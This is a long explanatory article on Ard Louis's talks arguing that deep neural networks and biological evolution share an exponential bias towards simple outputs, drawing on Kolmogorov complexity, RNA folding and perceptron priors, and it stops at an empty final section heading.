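# Ard Louis's public lectures and seminars on deep learning and Occam's razor

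## The talks and the puzzle they start from

Deep neural networks are the computer models behind most current artificial intelligence. They learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal settings, and they usually give good answers in cases that the examples did not include. Why they do so is an old question in machine learning theory. Ard Louis, a theoretical physicist at the Rudolf Peierls Centre for Theoretical Physics in Oxford, has argued for one answer in public lectures and research seminars since 2019. He holds that networks strongly favour simple rules, much as people applying Occam's razor favour simple explanations. He finds a similar bias in biological evolution and traces both to a theorem about random computer programs. The University of Oxford's *Deep neural networks and Occam's razor* introduces his group's 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, which makes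 the argument about networks.

### The talks

- February 2019: Louis (2019), in *Why the world is simple*, treated evolution and neural networks together. Oxford's podcast site has a 39-minute video and an abstract.
- 29 February 2020: *An Introduction to deep learning* opened a set of three Oxford lectures on machine learning in physics. Louis pitched it at newcomers and warned that experts would hear nothing new until the end. The University of Oxford provides captions for the whole lecture.
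- June 2020: a talk in the Physics ∩ ML series, for people who work between the two fields.
- 4 February 2021: Louis (2021), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, addressed researchers in the Machine Learning and Physics series (OXML), which Peter Braam and Philipp Windischhofer organised over Zoom. A listing survives.
- 2 July 2021: Louis used the same title for Técnico's *Mathematics, Physics & Machine Learning Seminar* (2021), an online series from Lisbon. This is the best-documented of the research talks, with an abstract and a long set of slides.
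- March 2022: a talk at Caltech.
- 28 April 2022: Louis (2022), in *An algorithmic version of Occam's razor in machine learning and biological evolution*, took both halves of the argument to Oxford's philosophy of physics seminar. An abstract survives.
- 20 January 2023: *Does evolution have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, a biological physics seminar in Oxford, for which OxTalks has a listing.
- 21 March 2025: Louis (2025), in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, updated the network half. The slides bear the date of the last day of the University of Oxford's *Physics for AI Workshop* (2025), which he co-organised.
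- 22 January 2026: Louis (2026), in *Does neural learning have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, came to the Sherrington Library in Oxford with a question for the audience, namely how the principle extends to neural learning. An abstract survives.
- 17 February 2026: Louis (2026), in *It's Raining Algorithms*, gave the evolutionary half to Oxford's Department of Biology, for members of the university only. Here too there is an abstract.

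He has also given the evolutionary version at Imperial College London (Louis, in *Does evolution have a built-in Occam's razor?*), to a Cambridge group on the theory of living matter (the University of Cambridge's *Does evolution have a built in Occam's razor?*) and at MIT, in 2024 or later. His confidence about networks varies between talks. In the abstract for Lisbon, Louis (2021) wrote that his group shows that networks have an exponential bias towards simple functions. For the MIT audience, he wrote only that the principle "may also extend to machine learning" (Louis, in *Does evolution have an inbuilt bias towards highly compressible phenotypes?*).

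### A doctor's table

Louis gave the Oxford lecture at the end of February 2020 and used a topical example. A doctor must decide whether to quarantine a patient and asks three yes-or-no questions: about a cough, about another symptom, and about a recent trip to Italy. A patient who answers no to all three goes home, and one who has just come from Italy goes into quarantine whatever the other answers. Suppose the doctor also quarantines anyone with both symptoms and sends everyone else home. The doctor then has a decision for each of the eight possible combinations of answers. This is a Boolean function, a rule that gives a yes or a no for every combination of answers to a set of yes-or-no questions.

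| Cough | Other symptom | Italy | Quarantine? | Role in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | training |
| yes | no | no | no | training |
| no | no | yes | yes | training |
| yes | no | yes | yes | training |
| no | yes | no | no | unseen |
| yes | yes | no | yes | unseen |
| no | yes | yes | yes | unseen |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | unseen |

A neural network computes such a rule by arithmetic. The answers enter as numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each node in the first layer multiplies them by its own weights and adds an offset to get z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b. It then passes z through an S-shaped curve such as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is near 0 for large negative z, exactly one half at z = 0, and near 1 for large positive z. The values from the first layer feed the next layer in the same way, and so on to a single final node, where a value above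 one half means quarantine. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters. Without the curve, extra layers would add nothing, because each layer would only multiply by a matrix, and a product of matrices is just another matrix.

One node is enough for this table. Weights of 1, 1 and 2 with an offset of −1.5 give z = −0.5 for a lone cough and z = +0.5 for both symptoms or for Italy alone, so the output crosses one half exactly where the doctor's answer changes. A single node cannot compute every short table, however. As Louis recounted, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out in 1969 that a one-node network cannot compute "one or the other but not both"; networks with more layers can compute it.

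In supervised learning, the kind Louis mostly discusses, an optimiser receives some rows with their correct answers and changes the network's weights until it reproduces those answers. The usual optimiser is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which measures the error on a batch of examples and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces it. A network generalises if it also gets the right answers when tested on rows that were not used in training.

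### Sixteen functions and no free lunch

If each of eight rows can be yes or no, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. Training the network on four rows until it gets them all right leaves the other four open, so 2⁴ = 16 functions fit the training data perfectly. In the University of Oxford lecture, Louis asked why the network typically arrives at a good one when it can produce any of the 16.

The training data don't favour any of the 16 functions over the others. For any unseen row, eight of the functions give yes and eight give no, so either prediction is right for exactly half of them. A complete set of predictions for the four unseen rows gets all four right for one function, three right for four functions, two for six, one for four, and none for the last. The average is two out of four, whether the predictions come from a neural network, a coin, or a doctor who quarantines everybody.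 This is a small example of the no-free-lunch theorem, by which every learner does equally well on unseen inputs when its performance is averaged equally over all possible target functions.

A learner can do better than a coin flip only if it is biased towards some of the 16 functions and the true one is among them. Such a bias is called an inductive bias. In the table above, the training rows are the four patients without the second symptom. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest questions would choose "quarantine if Italy", which fits all four. It is right on three of the four unseen rows, and misses only the patient with both symptoms and no trip. If the true function were instead the one of the 16 that gives the opposite of the doctor's answer on every unseen row, the same learner would be right on only one of the four. Louis proposes that neural networks have a similar bias towards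 simple functions, and that the targets people care about tend to be simple too.

Louis mostly argues by counting functions, without naming the no-free-lunch theorem. He never names it in the Oxford lecture or on the Lisbon slide that introduces the doctor's table. The name appears later in the Lisbon slides, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, on a page he reproduced from his group's 2019 conference paper. There the group uses the theorem to explain why a network did no better on truly random target functions than a learner that guesses among all the functions that fit.

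With n questions there are 2ⁿ rows and 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions, so each extra question squares the number of functions. In Lisbon, after the pandemic had begun, Louis used a table with seven questions (fever, cough, loss of smell, age over 50, heart problem, obesity, diabetes) and the decision whether to send the patient to hospital. That makes 128 rows and 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, functions. After training on half the rows, 2⁶⁴ functions still fit, or about 18 billion billion. With nine questions the total passes 10¹⁵⁴, which Louis said is far more than the universe could store. He connected this with James Lighthill's 1973 report to the British government, which helped to end an early wave of funding for artificial intelligence. Lighthill thought that this explosion of combinations would confine the field to toy problems. His argument would be correct for a learner with no inductive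 bias.

Louis has kept using the seven-question table since then, though by 2025 the age limit had risen to 60. He compares it to the Ising model, a grid of up-or-down magnets that physicists use to try out ideas about real materials. The table is small enough to study exhaustively in some respects, but it still has far too many possible functions for luck to play a part.

### What makes the success surprising

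Real networks are heavily overparameterised, meaning they have more adjustable parameters than training examples. Louis's standard example is AlexNet, the network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto that won the ImageNet picture-labelling contest in 2012 and set off the current boom. It had 60 million parameters, while the whole ImageNet collection, which has grown since then, has about 14 million pictures.

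Universal approximation theorems show that such networks can also approximate almost any function as closely as one likes, given the right weights. In the version Louis quoted in Oxford, layers of n + 4 nodes are enough for n inputs, so seven nodes are enough for the doctor's three questions, provided that the network can have as many layers as it needs. But the theorems show only that suitable weights exist, and training might never find the weights for the more complicated functions. The network's ability to represent those functions would then hardly matter.

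An experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues ruled out that explanation. Their paper, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, had 5,425 citations by March 2025, according to Louis. They replaced the correct labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of things such as aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats, with random ones. A network still learned to reproduce every training label, and did not need much more training to do it. Random labels have no pattern, so the network can only have memorised them. It could have memorised the correct labels too, and scored perfectly on the training data without being able to label new pictures. Yet with correct labels it does generalise. The network's capacity and its success in training are the same in both cases, so neither can explain why it generalises only with the correct labels.

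Louis overstated one detail in the University of Oxford lecture when he said that a network trained on random labels has "100 percent error" on new images. The error is about 90 percent, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes and a network performing at chance is right about one time in ten. His argument still holds, since it depends only on the difference between chance and real skill.

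Physicists have their own reason to find this odd, which Louis likes to explain with a story. Freeman Dyson once brought Enrico Fermi a particle-physics model with a handful of adjustable parameters. Unimpressed, Fermi quoted John von Neumann's boast that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with a fifth. Dyson went home to Cornell dejected. In 2010, Jürgen Mayer, Khaled Khairy and Jonathon Howard drew the elephant with four complex numbers, equivalent to eight real numbers. Students still learn that a model with too many parameters will fit anything and predict nothing. Statisticians have a more careful version called the bias-variance trade-off, in which a model that is too small misses the pattern and one that is too large fits the noise.

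To show that neural networks are an exception to the moral, Louis plots ten data points. A fifth-order polynomial follows them roughly. A 20th-order polynomial goes through every point but behaves very oddly in between, so nobody would trust it to predict an eleventh. He then adds the curves produced by networks with one to five hidden layers (the layers between input and output). These curves fit the data, look smooth, and lie almost on top of one another. On the Lisbon slides, each hidden layer has 1,000 nodes, so even the network with one hidden layer has about 3,000 parameters to fit ten points.

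This is a good illustration, but it really compares inductive biases rather than parameter counts. A 20th-order polynomial has 21 coefficients, so fitting ten points leaves eleven degrees of freedom. Infinitely many such polynomials pass through all the points, and some swing about much less than others. A particular fitting method happened to select the ugly curve on the slide. The smooth network curve was also selected, from an even larger set. A polynomial fit with a better inductive bias might not look so bad.

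### How much of a mystery is it?

The puzzle predates the current networks. Louis's 2025 slides include a list of open problems that the statistician Leo Breiman drew up in 1995, starting with the question of why heavily parameterised networks do not overfit. Louis separates this from the engineer's question of how to tune a working network to perform slightly better. His argument is about Breiman's question, so small differences between training methods are only weak evidence against it. The same slides quote "My best guess is divine benevolence", a 2024 remark by Noam Shazeer, one of the engineers behind modern language models.

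Andrew Gordon Wilson, a professor at New York University, however, argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that existing theory already accounts for much of what looks strange. He recommends models that can represent nearly any function but have a soft inductive bias, which favours simple functions where the data permit without ruling out others. He applies this idea to benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts well, and to double descent, in which the error on new data rises as a model grows and then falls again.

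This criticism of how Louis sets up his puzzle seems largely right. The "classical learning theory" on his slides rates a model by its capacity, roughly the range of functions it could fit, and it does fail for these networks. Theories that weigh functions by their probability before training fare better, and they are not new. The error bound that Louis himself presented in Lisbon builds on a theorem from 1998. He and Wilson hold similar views. Both combine a very expressive model with a preference for simplicity, and both think in Bayesian terms, giving unequal weights to the many functions that fit the data.

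A soft bias still needs an explanation, however. It is not obvious why layers of multiplication and squashing should favour simple functions, how strongly they do so, or which sense of "simple" is relevant. Louis has something more specific to say about these questions, and he begins with the thought experiment of a monkey at a keyboard.

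## The coding theorem and the link to evolution

### A monkey at a compiler

Suppose a monkey hits keys at random on a typewriter with N keys. The chance that it starts with the first M digits of π, plus the decimal point, is (1/N)^(M+1), so every further digit makes success N times less likely. In Lisbon, Louis then moved the monkey to a computer that treats whatever it types as a program in the language C. Dik Winter and Achim Flammenkamp have written a 133-character C program that prints the first 15,000 digits of π. The monkey types that program with probability (1/N)^133. With 50 keys, this is about one chance in 10²²⁶, against one in 10²⁵⁴⁸⁶ for typing the digits themselves. Both chances are negligible, but the program is far more likely because it is much shorter than the digits it prints. A typical string of 15,000 digits has no such short program, so the computer would not help the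 monkey produce it.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The choice of machine matters little because any universal machine can run a translator for programs written for another, so the two values of K differ by at most the length of the translator, whatever x is. A million repetitions of "01" have a very low K. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, which is this theory's definition of random. Louis warned on the slide that a string that looks random could be an encoded stretch of π.

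Leonid Levin's coding theorem of 1974 connects K(x) to probability. Feed random bits to a universal machine as its program, and let P(x) be the probability that it outputs x. For technical reasons no valid program may be the beginning of another, and a particular program of l bits then comes up with probability 2^(−l). The shortest program for x therefore contributes 2^(−K(x)) by itself. Longer programs for x add to this, and Levin proved that all of them together add no more than a constant factor:

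2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+O(1))

Here O(1) is a term that stays within a fixed limit for every x. Constants aside, an output that takes ten more bits to describe is about a thousand times less likely.

### A version for ordinary maps

Louis lists three serious problems with applying this theorem to anything in nature:

- Many systems of interest are not universal computers. A folding molecule cannot run an arbitrary program.
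- No general method can compute K(x), because it would have to work out which programs eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved that no method can do this for all programs.
- The theorem holds only up to constants that nobody knows, and these are sure to be negligible only for very complex outputs.

The monkey example in the University of Oxford lecture happens to illustrate the trouble with constants. Louis compared typing 100 alternating zeros and ones on a two-key keyboard, which has a probability of 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30), to typing a print command of about 19 characters. He admitted that the arithmetic didn't quite work. On a 50-key keyboard, the command has a lower probability, about 10^(−32). For such a short output, the extra keys reduce the probability enough to cancel the benefit of typing a shorter program.

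His group's replacement took two doctoral theses, by Kamaludin Dingle and Chico Camargo. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, considered any fixed rule f that turns a finite set of inputs into outputs. P(x) is now the fraction of inputs that give x, and the claim is that

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x)−b)

K̃(x) is an estimate of the complexity of x, usually from Lempel-Ziv compression, which looks for repeated patterns. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x, and one can often estimate them in advance. The default for b is zero, and a is roughly log₂(N_O) divided by the largest K̃ among the outputs, where N_O is the number of outputs. With these values, the upper bound for the most complex output is 1/N_O, the average probability of an output.

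The proof behind the formula is short. Given f and the input size n, a fixed program can run f on every input and list all the outputs with their probabilities. A standard technique called Shannon-Fano-Elias coding then gives each output a codeword of about log₂(1/P(x)) + 1 bits, so that likelier outputs get shorter codewords. An output that comes from one input in eight needs four bits, and one that comes from one in a million needs 21. The fixed program and the codeword together pick out x. Since K is the length of the shortest description, it cannot exceed the length of this one:

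K(x|f,n) ≤ log₂(1/P(x)) + O(1), and so P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|f,n)+O(1))

K(x|f,n) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given f and n. A common output always has a short program, because the program can identify it by its rank among the most common outputs of f.

So far this is a theorem. To replace K(x|f,n) with an estimate that ignores the map, Dingle and colleagues needed some conditions:

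- The map is simple, in that describing f and n takes far fewer bits than describing a typical output.
- There are many more inputs than outputs, so that probabilities have room to differ.
- There are many outputs.
- The map is nonlinear, since a linear one cannot favour any output.
- The map does not produce many pseudorandom outputs, such as digits of π, which a compression program rates as complex although K is low.

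The condition that the map be simple matters. Dingle and colleagues built one map from a 32-by-32 matrix of random numbers and another from a matrix with a short description. Both maps were extremely biased, with over half the inputs producing fewer than 0.1 percent of the outputs, but only the map with the simple matrix favoured simple outputs. The random matrix contains a lot of information, which can make a complex output common. The bound worked well for RNA folding, a model of the body's daily rhythm, a model of financial trading and a set of rules for drawing plants.

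The list of conditions is still provisional because, as Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, nobody fully understands which systems show simplicity bias. The logistic map, a standard example from chaos theory, shows it even though it can produce pseudorandom patterns. Fink goes further in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* and describes the bias of input-output maps as observed but unexplained. He offers a separate mathematical theory for one kind of layered machine.

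### A ceiling without a floor

Levin's theorem bounds an output's probability from above and below, but the version for ordinary maps bounds it only from above, as Louis noted on two of his Lisbon slides. A map that sends equally many inputs to each of its N_O outputs satisfies this bound without being biased. Every output has probability 1/N_O, which for simple outputs is far below the upper bound. So the bound cannot show that a map is biased, and someone has to show that separately, by sampling inputs or by a proof about the particular map. If a simple map is biased, the bound implies that any output with a high probability must be simple.

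Even in a biased map, many simple outputs are rare. The output of a randomly chosen input will probably lie near the ceiling, while an output picked at random from the list of outputs will probably lie well below it. In *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019), Dingle, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Louis found that outputs far below the ceiling come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so such outputs cannot take up much of the total probability. Complex outputs may also be common as a group because there are so many of them, although each one is rare.

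Louis tends to skip over this when he speaks to general audiences. In *Does Nature Prefer Symmetry?*, an interview on the Beauty at Work podcast, he said one can prove that every extra bit of description halves the likelihood of an outcome. In fact, only the upper bound on the likelihood halves, and only when a equals 1. He has also made stronger claims in his abstracts over time. In 2019, he wrote that the coding theorem "suggests" that many natural processes may be highly biased towards simple outputs. By January 2026, he was writing that it "predicts" an exponential bias in many of them. The earlier wording is better, because the theorem is about random programs on a universal computer, and bias in a molecule or an organism is an empirical finding.

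### RNA and protein clusters

Much of that evidence comes from evolution. Louis compares DNA to a recipe book rather than a blueprint. Mutations change the recipe (the genotype) at random, and chemistry and development turn it into a structure or trait (the phenotype). The genotype-phenotype map usually has far more inputs than outputs, and its rules stay much the same as sequences get longer. It is therefore a natural candidate for simplicity bias.

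RNA is the best-studied case. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of base, and it folds as some bases bond with others. Software can quickly and accurately predict the pattern of bonds, called the secondary structure, from the sequence. There are about 10¹⁸ sequences of length 30 but only an estimated 3 million structures, so the average structure has several hundred billion sequences. Sequences are distributed very unevenly among structures. At length 20 the most common structure has ten orders of magnitude more sequences than the rarest, according to *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, and at length 100 the estimated gap is over 50 orders of magnitude.

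*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) compares random RNA sequences with natural ones from a database of functional RNAs. At length 30, 40,554 natural sequences gave 17,603 different structures, about 0.6 percent of the possible ones, and these tended to be compressible. A structure's frequency in the database correlated with its frequency among random sequences at 0.71. At length 100, natural RNAs hardly ever share a structure, so the group sorted 932 of them into broad shapes that record only the arrangement of the paired stems. The correlation for these shapes was 0.92. Louis showed these results in Lisbon from a draft, and the figures are the same in the published paper.

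This agreement is impressive because random sampling leaves out natural selection. However, the 0.92 rests on only 16 or 17 shapes (the paper gives both numbers), so it is a test of rough outlines. The group used folding software for both the natural and the random sequences, so the result is that natural sequences fold much as random ones do according to the software, not that the measured shapes of natural molecules match a random sample.

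Many proteins work in clusters, called complexes, which assemble themselves when parts of the proteins' surfaces stick together. Six identical proteins can form a ring using one kind of contact, repeated six times, whereas an irregular complex may need several kinds. Johnston and colleagues examined 34,287 complexes from the Protein Data Bank and measured complexity by the number of distinct contact surfaces. Among complexes of six proteins, the most common arrangements were simple and highly symmetric, and symmetric arrangements appeared far more often than their share of all possible arrangements would predict.

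Selection could still explain that pattern, so the group also evolved clusters in a computer model in which square tiles stick together. They gave all 13,079,255 possible shapes of 16 tiles the same fitness. The 17 most symmetric shapes, just over a millionth of the total, still made up about 30 percent of the shapes that took over the population. Selection favoured clusters of 16 tiles in these runs, but it cannot have favoured the symmetric ones among them. The frequencies of real protein clusters fell with complexity much as they did in the tile model, although the group attributed the closeness of the match partly to chance.

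### The arrival of the frequent

Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, explained how a bias in what mutations produce can persist despite selection. If a population produces on average r mutants with a certain phenotype per generation, the chance of seeing none in t generations is about e^(−rt), so the median wait is about 0.69/r generations. In their models, r is roughly proportional to the phenotype's share of all genotypes, so a phenotype with a millionth of another's share takes about a million times as long to appear. The relation held over a wide range of population sizes and mutation rates, but was looser for RNA, where some common structures are hard to reach from a given starting point.

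They then simulated RNA populations that could improve by finding either a common structure or a rarer, fitter one. The common structure was much more likely to take over, even when the rare one was much fitter. Selection can act only on variants that already exist, and the rare structure usually did not appear in time.

Common structures probably have another advantage besides arriving early. Johnston and colleagues point out that simple phenotypes also withstand mutation better, because more of the neighbouring genotypes produce the same phenotype. A structure may therefore be frequent in nature partly because it lasts, and counting natural structures cannot distinguish this effect from that of arriving early.

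### The biologists' objections

Biologists have usually explained symmetry by looking for an advantage it brings. Louis told the University of Oxford that whether bias in the supply of variation affects the outcome of evolution has been "highly contested for many decades". He argues that selection still operates, but on a biased supply. The symmetric shape tends to appear first, and it stays if it works well enough. On the podcast he added that this explains the patterns "without having to worry about natural selection at all". That claim is too strong even for his own tile model, where selection set the size of the clusters.

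Sebastian Ocklenburg and Annakatrin Mundorf pointed out that asymmetry may be useful in the brain. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) saw no reason to disagree, noting that asymmetric structures are found at every scale in biology and that many have functional advantages. They proposed a balance between a general bias towards simplicity and particular selective pressures. From this they predicted that early body forms should be simpler than later ones, and that random mutations should tend to make structures simpler. They cited examples from teeth and leaves. The predictions matter because a theory that attributes simple structures to bias and complex ones to selection could otherwise explain any structure.

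It is unclear how far the argument extends beyond molecules. Johnston and colleagues accept that it may fail for traits that depend on many genes, where mutations may supply variation more evenly. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports simplicity bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that a computer grows from a few numerical genes, but warns that clear evidence from real development will be harder to get. Another difficulty is that real mutations start from an existing organism rather than a random genome. In 2025 Dingle and colleagues tested a version of the bound that uses the extra information needed to get from one phenotype to the next. The expected bias appeared in four of five biological models, but perhaps not in the fifth, a simplified model of protein folding. Few of the models passed all three of the group's tests of predictive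 accuracy.

Louis thinks biologists have good reason to be wary of deductive arguments like his. He said on the podcast that a physicist who trusts the premises will trust the conclusion, but that in biology a premise is often wrong without anyone having realised it.

### From genotypes to parameters

Louis carries the argument over to neural networks by matching the parts of one process to the parts of the other.

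| Evolution | Learning |
|---|---|
| genotype | the network's parameters |
| phenotype | the function that the network computes |
| random sampling of genotypes | random choice of parameters |
| fitness | success on the training data |
| search by mutation and selection | training, usually by stochastic gradient descent |

The map from parameters to functions seems to meet the conditions for the bound. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) that the instructions for this map stay short even when the functions become very complex. The instructions are to read the parameters, put them into the network and compute its output for every input. As with any other map, the bound does not establish whether this one is biased.

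If it is, the arrival of the frequent suggests that training should tend to find the functions with the largest share of parameter settings. Louis made this comparison in Lisbon. Its advantage is that neither process needs time to explore every possibility before it settles. But he uses the evolutionary result to make the training result plausible, while Johnston and colleagues cite the training result in support of the evolutionary one. Using the results this way is a reasonable source of ideas, but it doesn't give either claim independent support.

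The analogy also has limits. A network has to generalise, so its bias towards simplicity helps only if the target is simple too, whereas a symmetric protein cluster predicts nothing and only has to work. In Schaper and Louis's simulations, a common structure could beat a fitter one, but training normally continues until the network fits its data almost perfectly. The closest biological parallel is the tile model, in which every 16-tile shape was equally fit, just as the training data give no reason to prefer one function that fits them over another.

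The most important difference between evolution and neural network training is how they search. Mutations happen without regard to their effects, and selection sorts them afterwards, whereas each step of stochastic gradient descent goes in a direction that reduces the error. A guided search could in principle keep finding functions that random sampling would almost never find, and only experiments on trained networks can show whether it does.

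## Simplicity bias in neural networks before and after training

### From parameters to functions

Louis's argument depends on the parameter-function map, which takes a neural network's parameters as input and gives the whole function the network computes with them as output. People usually think of a network as a map from data, such as a patient's symptoms, to a decision. In the University of Oxford lecture, Louis warned that by inputs he meant the parameters, not the network's own inputs. For the doctor's three questions, one output of this map is a complete column of eight decisions, which can be written as a string of eight zeros and ones.

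The single node from the doctor's table, with weights of 1, 1 and 2 and an offset of −1.5, gives the string 00110111, reading down the table. If the first weight rises to 1.1, no decision changes and the string stays the same. If it rises to 2, a lone cough is enough for quarantine and the string becomes 01110111. Many parameter settings therefore give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. The prior P(f) is the probability that a network with randomly chosen parameters computes f.

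Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured the prior for the seven-question table. Their network had seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 nodes and one output, for a total of 2,001 parameters. They drew 10⁸ random settings of these parameters and recorded the string of 128 decisions each produced. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in the sample would be less than one in 10²². But some functions came up about once in every thousand draws or more often, which Louis put at 35 orders of magnitude above the rate expected if all functions were equally likely.

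Simple functions recurred most often. The group measured the complexity of each string with Lempel-Ziv compression, which gives a low score to all zeros or to an alternating pattern. The highest frequency at each score fell roughly exponentially as the score rose. The result hardly changed with other complexity measures or other reasonable ways of drawing the parameters. But 10⁸ draws can only measure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁸, and the full range extends some 30 orders of magnitude lower.

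In Lisbon, Louis also showed a larger example, a four-layer image network labelling 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The same labelling would recur too rarely to count, so the group estimated the probabilities mathematically. Labellings were more probable when fewer photographs could have the network's answer flipped by a slight change.

### A theorem about the simplest network

Sampling shows that the bias exists in particular networks. For the simplest kind of network, there is also a proof. It began with Chris Mingard, an Oxford undergraduate on a summer project about something else, who told Louis he thought he had proved something. His proof was not quite complete, but the group finished it and published it in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019).

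The theorem is about a perceptron with no threshold term, a single node that outputs "yes" when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ is above zero. The weights can come from any distribution in which each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its size and whatever the other weights are. Every possible number of "yes" rows, from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, then has the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ. The node can't output "yes" for all 2ⁿ rows because the row whose inputs are all 0 always gives a sum of zero.

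The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and then chooses their signs. With two questions and weights of size 3 and 1, there are four equally likely choices:

| Weights | Sum, first answer yes | Sum, second answer yes | Sum, both yes | Number of "yes" rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3, −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −3, 1 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| −3, −1 | −3 | −1 | −4 | 0 |

The group proved that, for any n and any sizes, each choice of signs gives a different number of "yes" rows. There are 2ⁿ choices of signs and 2ⁿ possible counts, so each count comes from exactly one choice.

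With seven questions, each count of "yes" rows from 0 to 127 has probability 1/128. Only the all-"no" function has no "yes" rows, so it gets the full 1/128. If every function were equally likely, it would get 1/2¹²⁸. A perceptron can compute exactly seven functions with a single "yes" row, one for each question. If it says yes to a patient with two symptoms, at least one of the two weights must be positive, so it also says yes to a patient with that symptom alone. These seven functions share 1/128, an average of 1/896 each. Many more functions share the 1/128 for each count near the middle of the range.

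Unlike the upper bound from the coding theorem, the theorem proves that a bias exists, but it covers only one kind of simplicity. The rule "yes if the patient has a fever" is very simple and has 64 "yes" rows, but the theorem does not imply that it is more probable than a complicated rule with the same number. The probabilities of functions with equal counts depend on how the weights are distributed. The group also proved that the bias towards lopsided functions grows as layers are added to infinitely wide networks of a common type.

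### Too many complex functions?

A typical random network could still compute a complex function even if each simple function is far more likely than each complex one, because there are so many more complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions of seven yes-or-no questions, only about one in a thousand has a description at least ten bits shorter than the maximum.

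The sampling experiment gives some support to this objection. Its ranked frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, with the function of rank r having a probability of about 1/(89r). If the law held for every function, about a million functions would be common enough to recur in 10⁸ draws, and together they would have only about a sixth of the total probability. Most random networks would therefore compute a function that appeared once or not at all in the experiment.

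Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, answered the objection by measuring P(K), the probability that a random network computes some function of complexity K, which is the sum of P(f) over all functions of that complexity. They took 10⁸ samples from a ten-layer network and found that P(K) was nearly flat. This is expected if P(f) falls as 2^(−K) while the number of functions rises as 2^K, since the two factors cancel. Louis had already shown an early version of the measurement in Lisbon.

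So the objection is correct that random networks are not typically simple, since their complexities vary widely. But a rough calculation shows that this wide spread is enough for Louis's purpose. Suppose the training data are 64 of the 128 rows. At each level of complexity, the functions that fit by luck together have about 2^(−64) of that level's probability. A target function with a 30-bit description fits by definition, and its prior is about 2^(−30) of a level's probability, or 17 billion times as much. Even after adding up the lucky fits over a hundred levels, the target is far more probable. If all functions were equally likely, the target would be one of 2⁶⁴ equally likely functions that fit.

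For this to work, the probability of a function has to fall with its complexity about as fast as the number of functions grows. When Mingard and colleagues started the networks from much larger weights, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, yet most random networks computed complex ones. The paper's title changed from a question to a statement when it appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

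### Why should training follow the prior?

Louis himself raises a more serious difficulty, which is that nobody trains a network by drawing random parameters until some fit, because that would take far too long. People use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead, and many researchers think that something about it leads to good solutions. He told the University of Oxford audience that people had good reasons to be sceptical on this point.

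One popular version of the opposing view attributes good generalisation to flatness. Each step of SGD uses only a batch of the data, so its direction is noisy, and the noise may push the parameters out of narrow valleys and into broad ones, where small changes hardly affect the error. Nitish Keskar and colleagues found in 2016 that small batches improved accuracy by up to 5 percent. However, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, point out that plain gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step, generalises almost as well when it converges. The noise can therefore explain only a small part of the success. Flatness is also hard to measure, because in many networks one can double the weights in one layer and halve them in the next, which changes the measured flatness but not the function.

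Louis replies by picturing a landscape in which every point is a setting of the parameters and the height is the error on the training data. Each function that fits the data occupies its own region at the bottom. The size of that region, weighted by how likely random parameters are to land there, determines the function's share of the Bayesian posterior. Training depends on the region's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which SGD ends up in the region. A region and its basin can differ in size, but if some regions are larger than others by many orders of magnitude, their basins should usually be larger too.

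This is an intuition rather than a proof, and it would not hold for every conceivable training method. Theoretical results connect SGD to the posterior, but under conditions that real training does not meet. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the connection requires noise that is equally strong in all directions and constant throughout training. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) deals with SGD at a constant step size, which approaches an optimum and then bounces around it. With the right settings, the points it visits are approximately samples from the posterior. Louis's group usually stops training as soon as the network fits its data, before any such steady state, so it finds the arrival of the frequent a better comparison.

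### A million trained networks

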